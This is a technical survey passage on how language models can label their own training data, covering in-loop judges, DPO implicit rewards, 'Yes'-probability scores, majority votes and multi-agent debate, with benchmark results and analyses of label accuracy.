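*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of a judge trained in the loop. Training the judge on its own scores could reinforce its biases, so the researchers instead created pairs in which one answer should be better because of how a model produced it.

J-Zero has three models. A Challenger invents tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger earns more when the Solver does badly, and the Solver earns more when its answers score well. GRPO trains both while the Judge stays fixed. The Judge then trains on two kinds of preference pair:

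- **Different roles.** The Solver and the Challenger both answer the same task, and the Solver's answer is labelled as better, because only the Solver has been trained to answer well.
- **Different methods.** The Challenger splits a task into smaller ones, the Solver answers each of them, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer is labelled as better than one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

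Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Chu and colleagues checked these labels in every round. They showed both answers in each pair to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model, and recorded how often it preferred the answer labelled better, excluding ties. For pairs based on roles, it agreed with the label 87.9 percent of the time at first and about 66 percent later. Chu and colleagues attribute the fall to harder tasks, on which both models struggled and the gap between them narrowed.

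The method-based pairs showed the opposite trend. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the combined answer only 21.1 percent of the time, so most of these labels were probably wrong. Splitting a task doesn't help if the Solver can't handle the parts. Agreement with the labels passed 50 percent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 percent. So for the first three rounds, half of the Judge's training rules produced mostly bad labels, which the more accurate role-based pairs had to outweigh.

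The system improved despite this. With a Solver based on Qwen3-4B-Base, average scores kept rising for all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero, two earlier systems without a trained judge, peaked in the second round. To isolate the effect of training the Judge, Chu and colleagues ran J-Zero with the Judge frozen. The two versions scored similarly for three rounds, then the frozen one levelled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended tasks, where the reward depends entirely on the Judge's assessment of quality. The trained Judge also improved on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models.

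Each round trained the Solver for only 15 steps, so ten rounds amount to 150 steps. J-Zero also isn't self-rewarding in the original sense. Its Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on a large set of curated preferences, and it shares no parameters with the Solver. Training the Solver therefore can't directly change the Judge's scores, as it can when one model does both jobs. Chu and colleagues leave for future work the case in which a single base model fills all three roles and the judge writes out its judgements.

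## Labels from the model's probabilities and from answer agreement

Scores on a five-point scale often tie, and a judge has to generate a passage of text for each one. A model can also rank its answers without writing about them. One score, the implicit reward, measures how much DPO training has raised a response's probability. Another is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. Majority labels instead depend only on whether the model's other samples reach the same final answer.

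### DICE: labels from the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues had left open whether a DPO-trained model could label its own data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, using a method called DICE. They started from Zephyr-7B-beta and a version of Llama-3 8B, both of which other researchers had trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In each round, the current model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards formed a preference pair.

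DICE scores responses against the model from one round earlier, because updating the reference to the current model would reset every implicit reward to zero. The score reflects what the model learned from UltraFeedback in the first round, and what changed during the first round of self-labelling, including any mistakes, in the second. Plain log-probability can also serve as a self-reward, but it would favour responses to which the model already assigns high probability.

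The implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. In Zephyr's first round, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE corrects for this by subtracting a penalty for each character:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and $|y|$ is the length of the response. A search finds the value of $\alpha$ that brings the average length difference closest to zero. For Zephyr, $\alpha$ was 0.023, so a response 100 characters longer than another needed an implicit reward 2.3 higher to rank equally with it.

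Most of the improvement depended on this correction. One round of training only on its own pairs raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7 to 13.3 percent without the penalty and to 18.9 percent with it. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4 percent. Setting $\alpha$ this way requires no outside labels, but it assumes that better answers are, on average, no longer than worse ones.

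DICE also replays some of the original UltraFeedback pairs, whose labels came from outside the model, so that the policy doesn't rely entirely on its own labels. The best share of replayed pairs in the training data was half for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama. Replay helped less than the length penalty did. Llama's best win rate was 27.6 percent with replay and 26.9 percent without it.

The table compares DICE with written scores that the same models generated using the rubric of Yuan and colleagues, without training as judges. All figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

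| Model and label | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, implicit reward | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Zephyr, written scores | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Llama-3, implicit reward | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama-3, written scores | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |

Two rounds of DICE added 8.0 points for Zephyr and 9.4 for Llama, but a third round reversed most of both gains. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the drop. They also tuned some settings on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which may have inflated the win rates slightly. On Arena-Hard, which they did not use for the main tuning, two rounds raised Llama from 22.3 to 39.1 percent, compared with 28.0 percent with written scores.

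The researchers also checked the labels directly, using 500 pairs from Zephyr's first round. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 percent of them. A separate reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data agreed on 62.4 percent, and one trained on 555,000 preferences agreed on 65.6 percent. However, the pairs came from DICE's dataset, which paired the responses that its own score placed furthest apart. The two reward models may have scored those responses nearly the same. The test also covered only the first round, so it can't show whether worse labels caused the later fall.

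### The probability of "Yes"

Despite its name, Implicit Preference Optimization doesn't use the implicit reward. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, show the model a prompt and a response, ask whether the response is good, and tell it to answer only "Yes" or "No". The score comes from the probabilities of those two words as the first token of the reply:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

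In one example, a correct program for computing Fibonacci numbers scores 0.67, and a version with an error in one line scores 0.35. *Constitutional AI* similarly used the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)", but it compared two responses at once. Here each response gets its own score, which can be any value between 0 and 1, so ties are rare.

Garg and colleagues tested the method with eight instruction-tuned models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The "Yes" score picked the better response in 60 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 50 percent for the five-point rubric.

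The rubric's results look worse than chance, since guessing would be right half the time. This is probably because the test counts a tie as an error and the rubric often gave both responses the same score. A training loop would drop tied pairs, so the comparison shows that the rubric produces fewer usable labels but gives little evidence of how often those labels are wrong.

The researchers also showed GPT-4o mini both responses and asked it to pick the better one. It chose correctly 80.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 82.6 percent for the "Yes" score and 54.4 percent for the rubric. Direct comparison was much better in mathematics, at 73.4 percent against 59.5.

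Accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the question. The method uses different questions for chat, code, mathematics and safety, which the researchers chose by testing candidates on samples from RewardBench. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions meant for other categories, its average accuracy fell from 77.7 to 58.4 percent.

High scores in mathematics did not carry over to another benchmark either. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was right on 98.2 percent of RewardBench's mathematics pairs but only 48.5 percent of RM-Bench's, which is no better than guessing. Its score on RewardBench may have reflected some difference between the responses other than correctness, such as their style.

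Garg and colleagues tested the labels in training by running one round of DPO on 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with four responses to each. They trained copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct on three sets of labels and averaged the results over five benchmarks. The starting model scored 50.8. Training on rubric scores lowered this to 48.0, while training on "Yes" scores raised it to 54.4 and training on labels from an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 53.1.

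The small lead over the reward model came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a minimum word count. On the other four benchmarks, the two averages were 58.2 and 58.5. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward model's labels scored higher, 14.9 to 13.2. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Garg and colleagues did not repeat the loop, so their experiment does not show whether the "Yes" score stays accurate as the model changes.

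### When a majority is more accurate than one answer

Majority labels grew out of self-consistency, an older technique that uses the same vote to choose a model's answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and each sample is right with probability $p$. The majority of three samples is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.6$, this is $0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$, so voting raises accuracy from 60 to 64.8 percent. With $p = 0.4$, it is $0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352$, so voting lowers accuracy from 40 to 35.2 percent. Voting selects the model's most likely answer more often than a single sample does, and the difference grows with more samples.

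This calculation treats the samples as independent. They are independent for a given model and question, because each is a separate random draw. But they all depend on what the model knows or misunderstands about that question, so across a set of questions their errors are correlated. For example, if a model is right 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half, a randomly chosen sample is wrong 40 percent of the time. But if one sample is wrong, the question is probably a hard one, and the chance that a second sample for the same question is wrong rises to 62.5 percent.

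The table shows how often the majority is right in each case.

| Accuracy of a single sample | 1 sample | 3 samples | 9 samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60.0% | 64.8% | 73.3% | 100% |
| 40% on every question | 40.0% | 35.2% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 90% on half, 30% on the other half | 60.0% | 59.4% | 54.9% | 50% |

The first and last models have the same average accuracy, yet voting helps one and harms the other. Average accuracy alone therefore can't show whether majority labels will be good.

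Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in majority labels used with DPO. First, the majority in a small sample may differ from the model's most likely answer. With two possible answers and $m$ samples, the probability of this is at most $\exp(-2m(p-\tfrac12)^2)$, where $p$ is the probability of the more likely answer. This bound shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. Second, the model's most likely answer may itself be wrong, which more samples can't fix. As $m$ grows, the share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of questions on which the most likely answer is wrong. Detecting these errors requires an outside check, because the model can be just as confident when the majority is wrong.

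Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can win a majority vote even when most samples are wrong. If 40 percent of samples are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 10 percent. But if 45 percent of samples make the same mistake, the correct answer loses. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such systematic mistakes can win the vote on complex reasoning tasks.

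### ScPO: preference pairs from votes

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) turned votes into preference pairs for iterative DPO. Its method, ScPO, samples eight responses to a mathematics problem and groups them by final answer. A response with the most common answer is labeled as chosen, and one with the least common answer as rejected. In the first round, ScPO discards problems where the most common answer gets less than half the votes.

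ScPO also gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner. If $V(y)$ is the number of samples that share the final answer of response $y$, and $k$ is the number of samples, the weight is

$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}$$

If six of eight samples answer 12, one answers 10 and one answers 15, the pair has a weight of $(6-1)/8 = 0.625$. With a split of five to three, the weight is 0.25. The weight multiplies both the DPO loss and the extra term that Pang and colleagues had added to keep the chosen solutions probable.

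Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B Base for two rounds on problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They added problems that an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B had written, and used no reference answers in training. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for one answer per problem.

| Source of labels | GSM8K start | GSM8K round 1 | GSM8K round 2 | MATH start | MATH round 1 | MATH round 2 |
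|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 41.2 | 61.0 | 63.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Ground truth | 41.2 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| Separate reward model | 41.2 | 48.7 | 50.1 | 14.5 | 18.1 | 18.1 |

After two rounds, training on majority labels came within a point of training on ground-truth labels on both benchmarks. The majority-vote model also had the extra problems, so the small gap doesn't mean that its labels were nearly perfect. When the researchers combined ground-truth labels with majority labels on the extra problems, GSM8K accuracy reached 66.6 percent. A third round with majority labels alone added less than half a point on either benchmark.

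The weighting helped, particularly at first. Giving every pair equal weight reduced first-round accuracy on GSM8K from 61.0 to 58.5 percent. The choice of threshold was a trade-off between the number of pairs and their quality, as the researchers showed on MATH by checking the pairs against the true answers afterwards:

| Votes required | Chosen accuracy minus rejected accuracy | Pairs | MATH accuracy after training |
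|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

A stricter threshold gives more accurate labels, but it also removes the problems on which the model's answers agree least, which may be the most useful for training. With a threshold of half the votes, only about 600 of the 6,700 MATH training problems produced a pair in the first round. The extra problems supplied the other 1,200 pairs.

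The threshold also needs to change as training goes on. The winning answer's share of the votes rose with each round, so the researchers raised the threshold to 70 percent on GSM8K and 60 percent on MATH for the second round. When the vote was unanimous, there was no answer to reject, so they took eight more samples at a higher temperature to find one.

Haoyu Wang and colleagues use the vote to weight training differently. When the votes on a question are split, their method gives more weight to pairs whose label agrees with what the policy has already learned, whereas ordinary DPO gives more weight to pairs that contradict the policy. Across six benchmarks and five models, the method matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 cases. It limits the damage from votes that might have gone the other way, but it can't correct a mistake that most samples share.

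### TTRL: votes as an online reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same signal for online reinforcement learning. The method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 responses to each question and takes the most common answer as the label. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the responses. When the question comes up again, the method recomputes the label from the updated policy's responses, so the label can change during training.

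The researchers trained on a benchmark's test questions without their answers and then measured accuracy on the same questions. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, before and after training. AIME 2024 and AMC are sets of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
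| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did almost as well as when it was trained on the true answers. Its single answers also became more accurate than the original model's majority votes. One would not expect this from the original labels alone. Zuo and colleagues attribute it partly to the repeated voting, since the labels can improve as the model does. Training on one benchmark also improved results on the others, so the model had not merely memorised its own majority answers.

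Some of the improvement probably came from learning to present answers properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3 percent of those of medium difficulty. Training on the easiest problems raised accuracy on them to 71.2 percent and cut responses to about a quarter of their previous length, so the model may simply have stopped writing more after reaching its answer. The gain on the hardest problems was 16.8 points, compared with 45.4 on the easiest. Results for Qwen models call for extra caution. Haoyu Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have reported gains from spurious rewards and warned that models may have memorised benchmark questions.

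TTRL also improved accuracy where most of its labels were wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct for only 37 percent of questions at the start of training, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit", in which a wrong answer doesn't match the wrong label and so correctly receives no reward. This happened with most wrong answers because they were widely scattered.

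That 92 percent overstates how useful the rewards are. Suppose 16 samples include three with the same wrong answer, one with the correct answer and 12 with other wrong answers. The most common answer becomes the label, even though it is wrong. The 12 scattered answers correctly receive 0, so 75 percent of the rewards are right. But GRPO gives each of the three matching answers an advantage of +2.08 and every other answer, including the correct one, −0.48, so it reinforces only a wrong answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states, in its explanation of how training can collapse, that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority.

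### Tasks without a single final answer

Voting requires a final answer that a program can extract and compare. If the model writes eight different essays, each gets one vote, so every pair has a weight of zero and ScPO has nothing to train on. Even in mathematics, voting compares only the final answers. ScPO picks at random among the responses that share the winning answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can become the chosen response.

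Agreement can also be measured on some tasks without a short answer. ScPO was applied to ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose solution is a whole table, and two responses counted as agreeing only if every cell matched. Two rounds of training raised the share of puzzles that Llama-3 8B Instruct solved from 11.6 to 18.1 percent, although the researchers trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions. Wrong tables rarely match exactly, so agreement was a strong sign of correctness, and in the first round two matching tables out of 16 were enough to keep a puzzle. For code, *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* uses agreement to build test cases. Programs that look different can be compared by running them on the same input, and the most common output becomes the expected one.

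For summaries and other open-ended writing, Prasad and colleagues suggest universal self-consistency, in which a model reads all the responses and selects the one most consistent with the rest. They did not test it in training. The label would again depend on a model's judgement, which can be biased by the length and position of responses. The response most like the others also may not be the best. The implicit reward and the "Yes" score can already label open-ended responses, since neither requires responses to match.

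## Labels from debates that end in a majority answer

A majority label counts answers that a model produced separately. If three samples reach three different answers, the vote has no winner, even when the reasoning in one sample would expose the mistakes in the other two. Consensus debate lets copies of the model read one another's reasoning before they vote. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a way to get better answers from a model without training it. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, describe the procedure:

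1. Several copies of a model answer the same question separately.
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning, or a summary of them, and writes a new answer. The copies can repeat this step.
3. The most common answer in the last round wins.

The copies of the model that argue also vote on the answer, whereas in judged debate an outside judge decides. The accuracy of a majority label therefore depends on whether the copies move towards right or wrong answers when they read each other's arguments.

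*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one debate that produced a correct label and one that produced a wrong label. In the first, three copies of the model calculated the price of an $80 jacket and $50 trousers after a 20 percent discount, and answered $156, $104 and $74. In the next round, one copy corrected its mistake of adding the discount, another fixed its arithmetic, and all three answered $104. In the second debate, the copies were asked when two travellers must leave home to catch a flight, and answered 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm. The correct answer was 5 pm, but the copy that had answered 7 pm switched to 9 pm, so 9 pm won by two votes to one, even though the third copy had explained the error.

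### Debate compared with a plain vote

Before any training, debate often gives better answers than a vote, but the advantage is uneven. Subramaniam and colleagues tested four models on three kinds of mathematics problem, and a debate between three copies of the same model beat a vote among three answers in all 12 cases. On the easier levels of MATH, the small model Phi-3 scored 45.6 percent alone, 47.2 percent with voting and 53.4 percent with debate. But a debate generates at least twice as many answers as the vote, so part of its lead may come from the extra computation.

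*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports results less favourable to debate. On GSM8K, voting among three answers beat the main debate scores for all six trained models. On GSM-Plus, a harder set of problems based on GSM8K, debate did better with the four Qwen models and voting with the two Llama models. In a second set of three-copy debate scores, reported for the Qwen models, debate beat voting on GSM8K for three of the four, by at most 1.4 points. The two methods evidently perform about equally well on easy problems.

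Srivastava and colleagues read through debates to find out why the gains were small. Copies often gave up a correct answer for another copy's confident but wrong one, and when two answers conflicted, they tended to side with the longer explanation. With three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28 percent of debates included such capitulation. Their new prompt tells each copy to say why its own answer might be wrong, criticise two of the other explanations, and change its answer only if it can add a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, this cut the average rate of capitulation from 28 to 13 percent and raised debate accuracy by 3.7 points.

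### Why training one model on debates stops helping

The simplest way to learn from debates is to fine-tune one model on the responses that match the final majority. Subramaniam and colleagues found that this helped for one round, after which accuracy levelled off and began to fall. They attribute the decline to a loss of variety. Responses at the end of a debate tend to share a style and a method, so a model trained on them repeatedly settles on a narrow range of responses. Copies of that model then reason alike and can correct little in each other's responses, so the next debate adds less.

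*Multiagent Finetuning* tries to preserve variety by training several models from the same starting point on different data. Three generators write the first answers, and three critics write the revised ones. Each generator trains only on its own first answers that match the debate's final majority. Each critic trains on exchanges in which its final answer matched that majority. Some of these exchanges began with the majority answer and others with a different one, so the critic learns both to keep an answer and to correct one. The training is supervised fine-tuning and uses no rejected responses.

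The majority answer is treated as correct throughout. If debaters switch from a correct answer to a wrong majority answer, the critic's training data includes that switch as a successful correction.

Training on 500 MATH problems raised Phi-3's debate accuracy from 53.4 to 58.8 percent after one round of training and to 66.0 percent after five. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 18.2 to 22.5 and then to 28.2 percent. After one round, debates among separate models were 2.0 to 5.0 points more accurate than debates among copies of a single fine-tuned model, depending on the base model. Most of these scores have a standard error of about 2 points, so the evidence for separate models comes mainly from the later rounds, in which they kept improving and the single model did not.

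Subramaniam and colleagues also measured variety directly. Over the rounds, each critic assigned lower probability to the other critics' responses. This suggests that the models were becoming less alike, though differences in style alone could produce the same result. A measure of how much the responses differed in meaning fell sharply when the method used a single model but stayed roughly constant when it used separate ones. A drawback is that the method produces six models that have to debate every new question, rather than one better model. The experiments used between 120 and 240 gigabytes of GPU memory and took 12 to 24 hours.

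### Debate, Train, Evolve

Srivastava and colleagues wanted to keep the benefit of debate in a single model that answers in one pass. In their method, copies debate each training question with the new prompt until they all agree or reach a limit of five rounds, when a majority vote decides. GRPO then trains the model with the reward

$$r(x,y) = 2\,[\,y = y^*] + 0.5\,[\,y \text{ has the required format}\,] + 0.5\,e^{-|y|/120},$$

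where $y^*$ is the debate's answer, each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. A well-formatted response of 120 tokens earns 2.68 if it matches the debate and 0.68 if it doesn't. The trained model replaces the old one in the next debate.

One round of training raised accuracy on GSM-Plus for all six models, by an average of 8.9 points. Answering alone, the trained models also scored an average of 2.4 points higher than the debates that had supplied their labels. On GSM8K, five models improved, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 90.7 to 88.3 percent.

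These averages probably overstate the method's gains. Srivastava and colleagues trained each model with six combinations of training length and sampling temperature, and most of the headline scores are the best of the six test results. Averaged over all six combinations, the gain on GSM-Plus is about 4.9 points. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 72.6 to 2.7 percent with one combination, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.7 to 0.2 percent with another. Someone without correct answers to test on might not know which version to keep.

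Much of the useful training data also came from questions that the copies never debated. When the researchers trained only on questions that had needed at least one round of criticism, accuracy on GSM-Plus was 4.4 points lower on average than with the full set. The full set was larger, which may explain part of the difference. But the copies had all agreed from the start on the additional questions, so those labels were unanimous votes.

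A second round of training added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B scored 73.6 percent on GSM8K after a second round with one group of settings and 35.6 percent with another. Sampling at a lower temperature kept the model closer to its previous version and made these drops smaller.

### MACA: preferring the majority's reasoning

Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), a method from Samanta and colleagues, turns debates into preference pairs. Three copies of a model answer a question, then read each other's responses and answer again. The most common answer in this second round is the label. Responses that reach this answer become the chosen responses, and the rest become the rejected ones.

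If the final answers are 12, 12 and 15, each response ending in 12 forms a pair with the response ending in 15. A unanimous debate, like a unanimous vote, produces no pairs. If all three answers differ, a random tie-break picks the winner, so the label carries no information about agreement. This was common with the weakest model, Qwen-2B, whose three copies all gave different answers on 45.6 percent of GSM8K questions before training.

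Samanta and colleagues tried four ways of training on the results:

- Supervised training imitates the majority responses and ignores the others.
- DPO trains on the pairs. The prompt includes the other copies' first-round responses, so the model also practises using them.
- KTO uses the same two groups of responses without pairing them.
- GRPO samples eight new responses to each question and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the debate's answer.

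With $\hat r$ as the implicit reward, the KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = -\lambda_+\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y^+))\big] - \lambda_-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\hat r(x,y^-))\big],$$

where $y^+$ is a majority response, $y^-$ is a minority response, and the weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ balance the two groups. Because each response counts separately, KTO can learn from a unanimous debate, which DPO has to drop.

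The researchers trained each model on 1,500 questions and tested it on 500 others. To save memory, they stored the models' weights in 4-bit form (quantisation) and cut every response off at 256 tokens. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-8B, the largest of the four models, when one copy answers alone and when three copies debate.

| Llama-8B | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
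|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, one copy | 22.93 | 23.16 | 29.66 | 39.42 | 46.00 |
| MATH, debate | 32.80 | 34.13 | 45.93 | 53.93 | 59.67 |
| GSM8K, one copy | 57.93 | 42.09 | 62.45 | 72.36 | 77.36 |
| GSM8K, debate | 74.00 | 66.27 | 81.53 | 81.00 | 81.93 |

On MATH, DPO raised the single model's accuracy from 22.93 to 46.00 percent and debate accuracy from 32.80 to 59.67 percent. One trained copy working alone did better than three untrained copies in debate. Supervised training on the same majority responses made almost no difference on MATH and reduced accuracy on GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that their self-rewarding model improved only when training included rejected answers.

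The gains were smaller with Phi-4B on MATH, where DPO left single-model accuracy unchanged at 34.6 percent and the best method, GRPO, added only 2.8 points. The two debate papers also disagree on which method is better. Srivastava and colleagues found GRPO ahead of DPO by about 5 points on GSM-Plus, while Samanta and colleagues usually found DPO or KTO ahead. The papers use different rewards, training lengths and debate formats, so the algorithm itself may not be the cause.

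### How accurate the debate labels are

Samanta and colleagues checked 2,226 responses to 742 problems, from several models and datasets, against the true answers. Majority responses were correct 68.0 percent of the time and minority responses 28.1 percent. When they instead sorted the same responses by the probability the model had assigned, high-probability responses were correct 51.5 percent of the time and low-probability ones 33.2 percent. Sorting by majority therefore separated correct responses from incorrect ones much more clearly. It also gave usable labels for 70.5 percent of problems, compared with 35.2 percent for sorting by probability.

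Debate labels still contain many errors. More than a quarter of the rejected responses were right. Since the chosen response always has a different answer from the rejected one, training on these pairs teaches the model to prefer a wrong answer.

An appendix reports runs that repeat the cycle of debate and training three times with each model. The table shows the results for Llama-8B, in percent. These runs were separate from the main ones, so the scores after one round differ slightly from the main results.

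| Llama-8B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, one copy | 22.93 | 44.53 | 44.67 | 44.87 |
| MATH, debate | 32.80 | 58.20 | 60.40 | 59.80 |
| GSM8K, one copy | 57.93 | 77.00 | 77.87 | 78.80 |
| GSM8K, debate | 74.00 | 82.80 | 82.60 | 85.60 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Across the four models and two benchmarks, a single copy was on average only 0.8 points more accurate after three rounds than after one. Every score remained well above its starting point.

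The debate scores also give a rough estimate of how accurate the next round's labels are, because they measure how often the majority answer is right on new questions. By that measure, the labels became much more accurate after one round and then stayed about the same. The labels in the preference pairs may have been less accurate than this estimate, since the pairs come only from questions on which the copies disagree. As training makes the copies agree more often, the questions they still disagree on are likely to be the hard ones, where the majority is right less often.

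### Whether the debate earns the gain

To measure how much the debate itself contributes, Samanta and colleagues also trained models on a vote among the first-round answers, which the copies gave before reading each other's responses. They combined this vote with GRPO, as TTRL does, and with DPO, as ScPO does but without its weighting of pairs. The table shows single-model accuracy in percent. The starting scores differ from those in the main results (Llama-8B starts at 36.0 percent on MATH here), so these figures are best compared only with each other.

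| Model and benchmark | Before training | Vote with GRPO | Vote with DPO | Debate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 9.4 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 40.2 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 39.8 | 45.9 | 39.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 36.0 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 26.4 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 72.8 | 50.5 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 76.4 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
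| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 67.8 | 54.3 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

With DPO, debate beat the plain vote in all eight cases, by about 7.5 points on average. The version of TTRL won both cases with Qwen-2B, by 1.3 and 0.7 points, which is less than the variation between its runs. It lost the other six and left both Llama models worse at GSM8K than before training.

These versions of the voting methods are weaker than the originals. They vote on three answers per question, whereas TTRL used 64 and ScPO used eight, and unlike TTRL, they don't update the labels during training.

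MACA was more accurate than ScPO (the vote with DPO) but also used more computation. It took 0.73 to 1.68 GPU-hours, compared with 0.075 to 0.58 for ScPO and 2.2 to 7.7 for TTRL (the vote with GRPO). A debate produces six responses per question, so a closer test would give the plain vote six independent responses as well.

MACA also differs from the plain vote by showing the model other copies' responses during training. A separate experiment removed this peer context but kept the rest of the debate training. Without it, the average copy did worse in the final round of a debate in seven of eight cases. Llama-8B's final-round accuracy on MATH, for example, was 51.5 percent instead of 57.8. But a copy answering alone scored 0.4 points higher on average without peer context, and Llama-8B scored 49.9 percent on MATH instead of 46.4. Peer context therefore seems to teach the model to debate, but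 it probably doesn't explain MACA's lead when one copy answers alone. That lead more likely comes from the second-round responses and labels, or from the extra computation used to produce them.

### Learning to finish within 256 tokens

Training on ground-truth labels gave almost the same results as training on debate labels. With DPO, Llama-8B answering alone scored 46.4 percent on MATH with debate labels and 45.1 percent with ground-truth labels. On GSM8K, the scores were 77.7 and 76.3 percent. In debate, training on ground-truth labels led to a score one point higher on MATH and 1.4 points lower on GSM8K.

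This is surprising when so many debate labels are wrong. One possible explanation is that some of the runs with true labels went badly, so they don't show the best that training could achieve. For instance, KTO with true labels reduced Llama-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.3 to 27.3 percent. The models may also have learned something besides correctness from both kinds of label. A response that runs out of tokens has no final answer, so it can match neither the majority answer nor the correct one. Training with either kind of label would then favour responses that finish in time and put the answer in the required format.

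The scores before training suggest that many responses did neither. On GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25 percent, Qwen-2B scored 0.5 percent and Llama-3B 0.7 percent. A model can hardly do that badly unless most of its answers are missing or unreadable. Training raised Qwen-2B to 16.7 percent, a large gain but still worse than guessing.

Samanta and colleagues tested the effect of the limit by raising it from 256 tokens to 512. The models had trained on debates with the 256-token limit. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training on three mathematics datasets together.

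| Model and benchmark | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, MATH | 32.0 → 53.2 | 60.8 → 67.2 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 69.6 → 80.4 | 76.8 → 76.6 |
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 24.6 → 46.2 | 43.0 → 54.2 |
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 10.4 → 22.6 | 32.8 → 48.4 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 27.0 → 54.8 | 47.4 → 72.0 |
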